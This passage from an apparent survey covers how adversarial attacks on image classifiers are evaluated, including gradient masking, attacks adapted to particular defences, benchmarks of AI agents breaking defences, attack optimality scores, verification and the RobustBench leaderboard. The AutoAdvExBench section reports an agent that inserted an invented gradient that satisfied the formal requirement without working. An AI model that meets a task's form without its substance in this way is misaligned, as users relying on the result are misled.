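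Diffusion purification applies the same idea with a stronger image model. DiffPure, the best-known example, runs the image through a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* cites 71.29% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the randomised version of AutoAttack.

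This defence combines two of the three causes of masking. The noise makes each gradient random, and the long chain of cleaning steps makes an exact gradient computationally demanding and possibly unstable. An attack adapted to this defence has to average gradients over enough draws of the noise and account for the whole chain. The figure of 71.29% comes from a fixed attack, so it is an upper bound, and the true value may be much lower. The results for PixelDefend and ME-Net give good reason to expect a lower figure from an attack designed for this defence.

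*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes its own defence, which raises the same question. The defence uses a network of coupled oscillators that start from random states. The paper reports 76.63% accuracy under the randomised AutoAttack, with 20 gradients averaged per step, as well as results for black-box attacks, transferred images and tests with more steps. These checks are more thorough than most, but they test for known signs of masking, and Popovic and colleagues showed that those signs are inconclusive.

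### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 shows how much a careful attack can change the result. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them into one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax combines them in three steps:

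1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. Take the third-highest score for each class as its final logit.

This prevents one or two layers with extreme scores from deciding the result. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. An attack that steered a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which many people take as a sign of useful gradients.

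Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 images at 8/255. Each row from PGD onwards adds one change to the row before it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
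| Attack a copy that averages the logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while searching for adversarial images, then testing those images on the full defence. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, images made without it should have failed against the full defence. They succeeded, which shows that CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient. The defence's randomness hid the gradient further, so the attack needed up to 100 random draws per step. In a test on 32 images, Zhang and colleagues found that too few draws made the attack much weaker, but more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

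They also tested the original evaluation. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the images. A test like this reveals a weak attack without requiring a better one, so it is useful to designers who don't know how someone might break their defence.

The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. The total change could therefore be up to ten times too large. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and now save the finished images. A separate program checks these images against the limit and runs them through the original defence.

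### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own analysis. The automated search of 2021 weakened this claim by combining known techniques. AI agents challenge it more seriously because they can read a defence's code and write new programs.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can adapt attacks to individual defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual ℓ∞ limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images. A program can check the images, so the benchmark needs no human judges.

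General-purpose coding agents broke none of the published defences, but Carlini and colleagues did better with an agent that worked in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 defences reached each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 version of the study.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
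| Succeed with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Succeed with many steps | 11 |

Forty of the 51 attempts failed, half of them at the first stage, before the agent began designing an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Masking caused most of the later failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. This met the formal requirement but gave the attack no useful direction. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence hardly helped.

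Results improved within months. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that several agents together broke 37%. On the simplified defences, the figures were 79% and 87%. The agents could therefore attack most of the underlying ideas, but had trouble with researchers' messy published code. These models are now well over a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so current agents could probably break more than 37%.

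*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

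## How close attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

Developers often call a new attack state of the art because it beats the older attacks they tested, but this does not show how many adversarial examples all of these attacks missed. Researchers can learn more by comparing the attack's perturbation for each image with the smallest one found by any known attack, or by proving that no smaller perturbation exists. The comparison works for models of any size, but the smallest known perturbation may still be larger than necessary. A proof rules this out, but researchers can obtain one only for some networks, most of them small.

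### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks with the best known result. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found, and they draw a reference robustness curve from these distances. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to the reference:

1. Find ε₀, the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero.
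2. Measure the area under the reference curve and the area under the attack's curve, both from 0 to ε₀.
3. Multiply the model's ordinary accuracy by ε₀. This is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds.
4. Compute the score as (no-success area − attack's area) / (no-success area − reference area).

The score is 1 if the attack matches the reference on every image and 0 if it causes no errors within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over several models and give the result as a percentage.

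The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For example, if the smallest known perturbations of five images have ℓ2 norms of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and ε₀ is 0.9, then the reference area is 2.1/5 = 0.42 and the no-success area is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

| | Distances found | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
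| Attack A | 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Attack B | 0, 0.35, 0.45, 0.75, 1.2 | 40% | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Attack A has the higher score because it finds the smallest known perturbation for all but one image. At a budget of 0.5, however, Attack B gives the correct robust accuracy, while Attack A overestimates it by 20 points. The best attack over the whole curve may therefore not be the best at the budget a leaderboard uses.

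An attack can also score 99% when some of its perturbations are more than 1% larger than the smallest known ones, because the single most robust image sets ε₀. If the last image had a smallest known perturbation of 9 instead of 0.9, and Attack A found it, the attack would score 0.99 despite the same mistake on the third image.

### Leaders and faulty code

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations, 42 of them in ℓ2 and 33 in ℓ∞. The code came from six software libraries and from the attacks' original developers. The nine target models were five CIFAR-10 networks, including an undefended one and one that uses k-winners-take-all, and four ImageNet networks. They ran each attack with its default settings on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

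To enforce the limit of 2,000 queries per image, AttackBench wraps the model in a program that counts queries and returns zero gradients once the attack reaches the limit. The program also saves the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds, in case the attack returns a worse one.

In ℓ∞, targeted APGD scored highest on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). Untargeted APGD was 0.1 points behind on CIFAR-10. In ℓ2, DDN and untargeted APGD tied for first on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%, and DDN also came first on ImageNet, where targeted APGD scored 98.1%. The top five ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 were within about two points of each other, so none was clearly the best. FGSM scored much lower in ℓ∞, at 62.9%, as did one version of DeepFool in ℓ2, at 40.6%.

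No first-place attack used a fixed step size, and nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient so that its length did not affect the step size. No attack scored 100%, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations that other attacks found. The ImageNet scores may be slightly too high because their reference curves came from fewer attacks (ten in ℓ∞ and nine in ℓ2), although Cinà and colleagues dropped only implementations that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

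Different implementations of the same attack sometimes scored very differently. On ImageNet, untargeted APGD scored 97% in ℓ∞ with the AdvLib library's code but only 39.1% with the original code. In ℓ2, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy.

The loss probably does not explain the whole gap. When Croce and Hein attacked an ImageNet model in ℓ∞, untargeted APGD left 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with DLR, so cross-entropy was slightly stronger. Another possible cause is that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch, which could make the search over budgets more effective.

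The version of APGD in a third source, the ART library, scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 20 points lower than the best version. By default it uses five random starts instead of one, so it runs out of queries before the search reaches small perturbation budgets. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack waste queries by making two backward passes when one is enough. Other implementations crashed. A new attack can therefore seem better than an older one only because its developers compared it with a poor implementation.

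### Building an ensemble query by query

Since no single attack reached the reference curve, Scionis and colleagues looked for the combination that came closest to it for a given number of queries. Their pool contained six minimum-norm attacks for ℓ2 and three for ℓ∞, including their own APGD-min with two losses. They ran each attack in its basic form and against nine target classes, and also ran most of them with five random restarts. Each run had up to 1,000 queries, and they saved the best distance after every ten so they could later evaluate shorter runs.

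A greedy procedure like AutoAE's then distributes the queries, using results on 17 training models. At each stage it either adds a run or lengthens one already chosen, in steps of 100 queries. It picks the option that most raises the average optimality score per extra query, whereas AutoAE counts newly broken images at a single budget.

Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so a tester can begin with the smallest and continue if the result is inconclusive. The table shows how the smallest and largest ensembles divide their queries, including those used for restarts and targeted runs.

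| Attack | ℓ2, 4,000 | ℓ2, 12,000 | ℓ∞, 4,000 | ℓ∞, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-min, both losses | 1,600 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7,500 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 6,100 | not in pool | not in pool |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 3,000 | not in pool | not in pool |
| FMN | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

DDN was in the ℓ2 pool and had ranked first for ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet in AttackBench, but the procedure assigned it no queries, presumably because the other attacks in the pool already did well on the same images.

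### The ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 models they had not used to build the ensembles, and compared the results with AutoAttack's at the standard budgets and over the whole robustness curve. The table shows the results with 12,000 queries.

| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard budget: models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
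| Standard budget: average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Whole curve: models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Whole curve: average score of AutoAttack | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Whole curve: average score of the ensemble | 99.6% | 99.6% |

With only 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on every model at the standard ℓ2 budget. With 12,000, its average advantage was 2.9 points on the five ImageNet models and 0.7 on the eight CIFAR-10 models. But none of these 13 models was trained for ℓ2 robustness, and the advantage almost disappeared on the four models in the training group that were trained for it.

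In ℓ∞, the ensemble's average disadvantage of 0.2 points amounts to two images in 1,000. The ensemble also used more computation there: 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691, depending on the model. However, the ensemble's 12,000 queries produce the whole curve.

The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues chose their members to maximise that score. They also approximated AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, the approximation makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Such errors could matter in ℓ∞, where the average scores differ by less than half a point, but they are less likely to explain the gap in ℓ2.

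These results give no reason to replace AutoAttack with the ensembles when reporting robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The ensembles are more useful for plotting robust accuracy over the full range of perturbation sizes.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models under AutoAttack at different perturbation budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across budgets. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

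Which of two models is more robust in ℓ2 can change with the perturbation budget. At the standard budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ robustness kept 70.3% accuracy under the largest ensemble, while one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model is more robust.

In ℓ∞, the researchers saw only one pair of models change order above the standard budget, so most of the changes must happen at smaller budgets, where a model's accuracy on unperturbed images has more influence on its rank. The standard ranking is therefore a better guide to robustness against large ℓ∞ perturbations than the total number of changes suggests.

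To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose a defence optimality index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the models achieves. These distances give the curve of an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model on each image. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. In the example above, the model trained for three norms has an index of 60.4% in ℓ2, slightly higher than the other model's 59.5%, although it is more than 11 points behind at the standard budget.

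The index still depends on a choice about how to weight perturbation budgets. It weights them all equally up to the budget where the ideal curve reaches zero, and some of these budgets may allow perturbations large enough to change what the image shows.

Both the index and the attack scores come from tests on only 1,000 images per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They are also relative to a particular pool, so adding an attack or model can change the scores of the others. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fairly evaluate models that mask their gradients.

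Masked gradients also weaken a suggested shortcut for comparing models, which is to reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, but a different attack might lower the established model's curve even further if that model's gradients are masked.

### How a proof works

Verification is the search for a proof that no permitted perturbation changes a model's label. Most methods are designed for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network's margin is a linear function of the pixel values, and standard software can find its minimum. Verification is difficult because N units can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states.

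Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by δ, which lies between −1 and 1. A small network has two ReLU units that output max(δ, 0) and max(−δ, 0), and its margin is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output can be as high as 1, so bounding the units separately only proves that the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to determine whether an adversarial example exists.

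Splitting the problem into cases shows, however, that the two outputs can never both be 1. If δ is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If δ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the margin is again above zero. The network is therefore robust at this image.

An incomplete verifier uses only the simpler kind of bound. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to compute. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains that if no point in the larger set changes the label, no real perturbation can. If some point does change the label, the result is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to a real image.

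An exact, or complete, verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a general way to do this. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the case if the margin must stay positive, and otherwise splits it again. The method also works for networks with units other than ReLUs, as long as suitable bounds can be derived for those units.

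Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the same problem in a form that commercial optimisation software can solve. For a unit with input z and output y, they add a switch a that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

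The constraints force the unit's output y to be 0 when the switch a is 0, and to equal its input z when a is 1. If the bounds show that z cannot change sign within the perturbation budget, the unit needs no switch. Good bounds can therefore remove most of the cases before the search starts.

### The true value between certificate and attack

The share of images with a proof of robustness is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share of images with neither a proof nor a known adversarial example.

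These bounds are very close for one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study of AutoAttack. Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained the network in 2020 with a method that makes robustness easier to prove. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a verifier certified 93.32% of the 10,000 test images, and the network still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 64 images. The originally published robust accuracy of 96.38% was at least 2.42 points too high.

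The accuracy of AutoAttack's estimate came mostly from Square Attack, which uses no gradients and on its own left the network with 93.97% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack, targeted APGD, left 94.88%, at least 0.92 points above AutoAttack's combined result. A pool of only gradient attacks, such as the one Scionis and colleagues used, might have given a less accurate figure for this network.

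### What exact answers reveal about attacks

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST networks. Four of them shared a design with 4,804 ReLU units, and each was trained for a different ℓ∞ budget with the method from *Provable defenses*. The table compares the exact figures with the share that the same method could certify and the accuracy under PGD attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | Earlier certificate | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PGD's overestimate |
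|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 9.76 points |

PGD was almost exact at the smallest budget, but at the largest it failed to find existing adversarial examples for nearly a tenth of all test images. Its estimate was still closer to the true value than the incomplete verifier's in every row. Both methods can be far from the true value, because an attack can overestimate robustness and an incomplete verifier can underestimate it.

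PGD usually succeeded when the smallest adversarial perturbation was much smaller than the budget, but its success rate fell sharply as that perturbation approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that when the two are close, only a small part of the ball leads the attack to an adversarial example, so a random starting point is less likely to be in it. They used one random start per image in this analysis, and restarts or targeted runs would probably have found some of the examples that PGD missed.

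This pattern means a designer could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that the smallest harmful perturbations lie just inside the budget. A minimum-norm attack could also overstate such a network's robustness if its perturbations were even slightly larger than the smallest ones.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested a minimum-norm attack directly in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They trained an MNIST network with only 72 hidden units and used the Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to ℓ∞, to make it misclassify ten digit images as each of the nine other classes. They then ran Reluplex, an exact verifier, repeatedly to narrow the range containing the size of the smallest possible perturbation to a width of 0.001.

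| Network | Runs that finished | Average size, Carlini–Wagner | Average smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

In both networks, the smallest perturbation was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the view of Mądry's group that gradient attacks come close to the worst case. In many cases, though, the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller. For one digit in the adversarially trained network, the smallest perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target class.

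The attack failed in these cases because the gradient initially led it away from the best solution and towards a worse local minimum. The same attack found the smallest perturbation when it started from an image already moved a short distance in the right direction. Random first steps did not help much.

These averages are uncertain because more than half of the runs on the ordinary network did not finish, and the unfinished runs may differ from the others. The attack is also old, and its designers intended it for ℓ2. The experiment shows that gradient attacks can miss much smaller perturbations even in a tiny network, but it does not measure how often APGD or a modern ensemble would miss them.

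The same method can test a defence without relying on any attack, so gradient masking cannot make the defence look stronger than it is. On the 35 cases that the verifier solved for the networks both with and without Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the training increased the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2, although it reduced the smallest perturbation in seven cases. The average improvement is therefore real for this network and these cases.

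All these exact results concern ℓ∞. Tjeng and colleagues' formulation also covers ℓ2, but finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation requires software that can minimise a quadratic function, because the perturbation's squared length is a sum of squares. Evidence of how close ℓ2 attacks come to the smallest perturbation comes much more from comparing attacks with each other.

### Using a verifier's search as an attack

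Exact verification can find adversarial examples as well as rule them out. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which builds on this idea. It searches through combinations of active and inactive units instead of following the gradient from one image to the next.

The search starts with all the units undecided and fixes the states of a few at a time. Fixing D units creates 2ᴰ cases. For each case, a fast verifier running on graphics processors computes a lower bound on the margin. The attack discards cases with a positive bound, which cannot contain an adversarial example, and picks some of the others to split further. It is more likely to pick cases with smaller bounds. A verifier would have to resolve every remaining case, but an attack needs only one that contains an adversarial example,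 so it can keep splitting the most promising ones.

BaB-Attack also uses ordinary attacks that nearly succeeded. It records which units are active in each near miss, keeps most of those states fixed and searches over the rest. It also looks for states that many near misses share and fixes them early, which shrinks the search.

Zhang and colleagues aimed BaB-Attack at images that no verifier could certify and that had survived both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts, according to Zhang's talk on the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. The attack found adversarial examples for some of these images. It was about ten times faster than applying a general-purpose solver to the whole problem, but still slower than ordinary attacks.

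AutoAttack therefore overstated the robustness of some networks, even when half a million PGD steps per image gave the same result. The test used small ReLU networks and deliberately difficult images, so it does not show that AutoAttack makes large errors on typical benchmark models.

### Why proofs are harder for larger networks

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of units. Tjeng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units against perturbations of up to 8/255 and placed its robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%. Their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network had been trained to make proofs easy and classified only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly.

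The number of units that can change state within the perturbation budget matters more. Two MNIST networks with 4,804 units each show this effect at a budget of 0.1.

| Training | Units that might change state, average | Time per image | Bounds on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for certification | 121 | 3.5 seconds | 95.62% (exact) |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 546 | 136 seconds | 92.79% to 95.79% |

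The adversarially trained network took almost 40 times as long, and 3% of the images remained undecided. It may be just as robust as the other network, but its robustness is much harder to prove.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains why this problem grows with network size. When many units might change state, fixing one simplifies the verification only slightly, so the verifier needs far more splits. The bounds for each case also tend to be loose, which makes cases harder to discard. The paper reports that splitting becomes increasingly ineffective on larger networks and on those not trained to be easy to certify.

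Training a network for certification avoids some of this difficulty but has usually reduced its performance. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that certified defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues still described a large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, even for some small models. Researchers therefore had to judge attacks on the large adversarially trained networks of that time mainly by comparing them with other attacks.

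## The RobustBench leaderboard as a yardstick

RobustBench made AutoAttack the common test for networks too large for exact verification. The leaderboard has a separate table for each data set and norm, each with a fixed perturbation budget.

### Rules for entry

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on the submitted models instead of relying on the developers' results. Developers must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model, though the organisers will keep it private on request. Without the model, an entry counts as unverified and the organisers may later remove it.

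If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard records that figure too and treats the lowest one as the best known estimate of robust accuracy. The difference is often tiny. In late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 model kept 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.87% in its developers' own test, a difference of one image. The gap was much larger for Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, which kept 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. After this case, they added the automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

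The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model, because they can make standard attacks fail without being more robust:

- **Models with zero gradients**, for example because they round their input. Gradient attacks have no direction to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker. BPDA can work, but someone has to choose an approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **Models with a random component.** Averaging the gradient over many draws is not always enough to attack them. The same image can also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition.
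- **Models that run an optimisation loop for each image they classify.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or slow, and attackers usually need to design losses by hand.

These rules exclude whole lines of research, including diffusion purification (because of its randomness) and Defense-GAN (because of its optimisation loop). Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they put reliable scores ahead of openness to every defence. They plan to lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for such models appears. The top-ranked model is therefore the most robust of those that AutoAttack can test reasonably well. The rules also do not catch every misleading case, since Xiao and colleagues' network satisfied all three.

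### Scores in 2020 and 2026

In late 2020, the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, had two leaderboards, both for CIFAR-10. The table below compares their top entries with those in the leaderboards that Croce and colleagues distributed with the RobustBench software as of May 2026.

| Data set and budget | Best in late 2020 | Best in May 2026 | Date of the leading paper |
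|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 65.87% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.53% | 84.97% | February 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | no table | 59.68% | December 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | no table | no table | – |

The best ImageNet model from a 2020 paper has a robust accuracy of 38.14% in the later table, and the ImageNet record has since risen by more than 21 points.

None of the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 entries comes from a paper dated after 2024. This may partly reflect slow upkeep, since an August 2025 Ecosyste.ms record dates the last change to the project's code to March 2025.

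The rise on CIFAR-10 comes from better models, because the test stayed the same. Carmon and colleagues' network scores 59.53% in both the old and new tables, and the TRADES network scores 53.08% in both. Changing the attack can move a score much more than six years of better defences have. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the adversarial interpolation defence kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD, close to the 2026 record, but its score on the 2020 leaderboard is 36.45%.

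Any gains new models made by exploiting weaknesses in AutoAttack explain little of the 7.84-point rise in ℓ∞, since even Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks lowered most leading models' scores by less than 0.2 points.

Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it on many models using similar computation. Adaptive Auto Attack and PMA+ seem to meet this condition in their developers' tests. But switching would lower most scores by only about 0.1 points, and the organisers would have to retest every old model to keep the table consistent.

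Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training data. Four entries in the ℓ∞ table use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16:

| Year | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

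Training methods also improved over these years, so the data may not account for the full 13.55 points. On ImageNet, the network design changed too, from a WideResNet in the best 2020 model to Swin-L, a transformer, in the current leader.

### How far adversarial training can scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data could solve the CIFAR-10 problem at 8/255. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas that predict a model's loss under attack. The simplest one that accounts for image quality has the form

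L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces E. Even for a perfect image generator, two versions of the fit put E at 0.48 and 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues convert this into a limit of about 90% robust accuracy.

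The formulas also show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. According to them, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training computation and more images. The record of 73.71% came from a larger network trained on 500 million images.

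Further gains from scale alone would require an enormous amount of computation. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading 2024 graphics processors.

These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used one family of networks and one training method. They are good evidence that scaling up this setup alone is impractical, but weaker evidence for a limit of exactly 90%. The fitted accuracies also come from a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

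### Attacked images that people mislabel

The same researchers examined the images for the cause of this limit. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

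On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 difficult attacked images. If they classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. They did about 25% better on the originals of the difficult images, so the attack caused most of their errors, though some of these small pictures were hard to recognise anyway.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, usually because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest showed no clear object.

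A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore lose points on the invalid images. If it got all the valid images right and all the invalid ones wrong, it would score 92.73% on this set. The best model is about 19 points below that figure and 26 points below a perfect score. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the model's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

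Neither 90.46% nor 92.73% is an exact ceiling. AutoAttack searched only for images that fooled one network, so some of the 7,371 other balls may also contain a point at which people would change their answer. That would lower the limit for a classifier that agrees with people. A network could also score above that limit by keeping the original label where people no longer see that object, although this would hardly be an improvement in vision.

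The study also used only three human labellers, all from the research team. Its agreement with the predicted limit of 90% could be partly a coincidence. But even a much lower count of invalid images would matter for the ranking, because the first two CIFAR-10 models differ by 0.61 points, or 61 images, while the study found 727 images with doubtful labels.

### Shortened and substituted tests

Small changes to the test can also alter a model's rank, because many models have similar scores. The ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 contains 75 models, not counting the ordinarily trained one. The median gap between adjacent models is 0.25 percentage points, or 25 images, and 52 of the 74 gaps are below half a point. On ImageNet, where the standard command uses 5,000 images, the top two models are 0.12 points apart, or six images.

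*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a shortened test for these models. It left out FAB, cut the attack steps from 100 to 40, and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The paper's stated error for this test is about 0.5 points, twice the median gap. For example, an adversarially trained network by Jia and colleagues scored 58.0% instead of the leaderboard's 57.61%, enough to rise three places.

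The choice of images adds an error that can go in either direction. For a model with about 74% robust accuracy, drawing 2,500 images at random from the 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.8 points relative to the full test. The paper's results show that the correction of 0.5 points does not always work:

| Model | Leaderboard | Shortened test |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson et al., CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 74.1% |
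| Cui et al., CIFAR-10 | 67.73% | 67.7% |
| Cui et al., CIFAR-100 | 39.18% | 38.6% |
| Xu et al., ImageNet | 59.68% | 58.3% |
| Amini et al., ImageNet | 58.22% | 58.5% |

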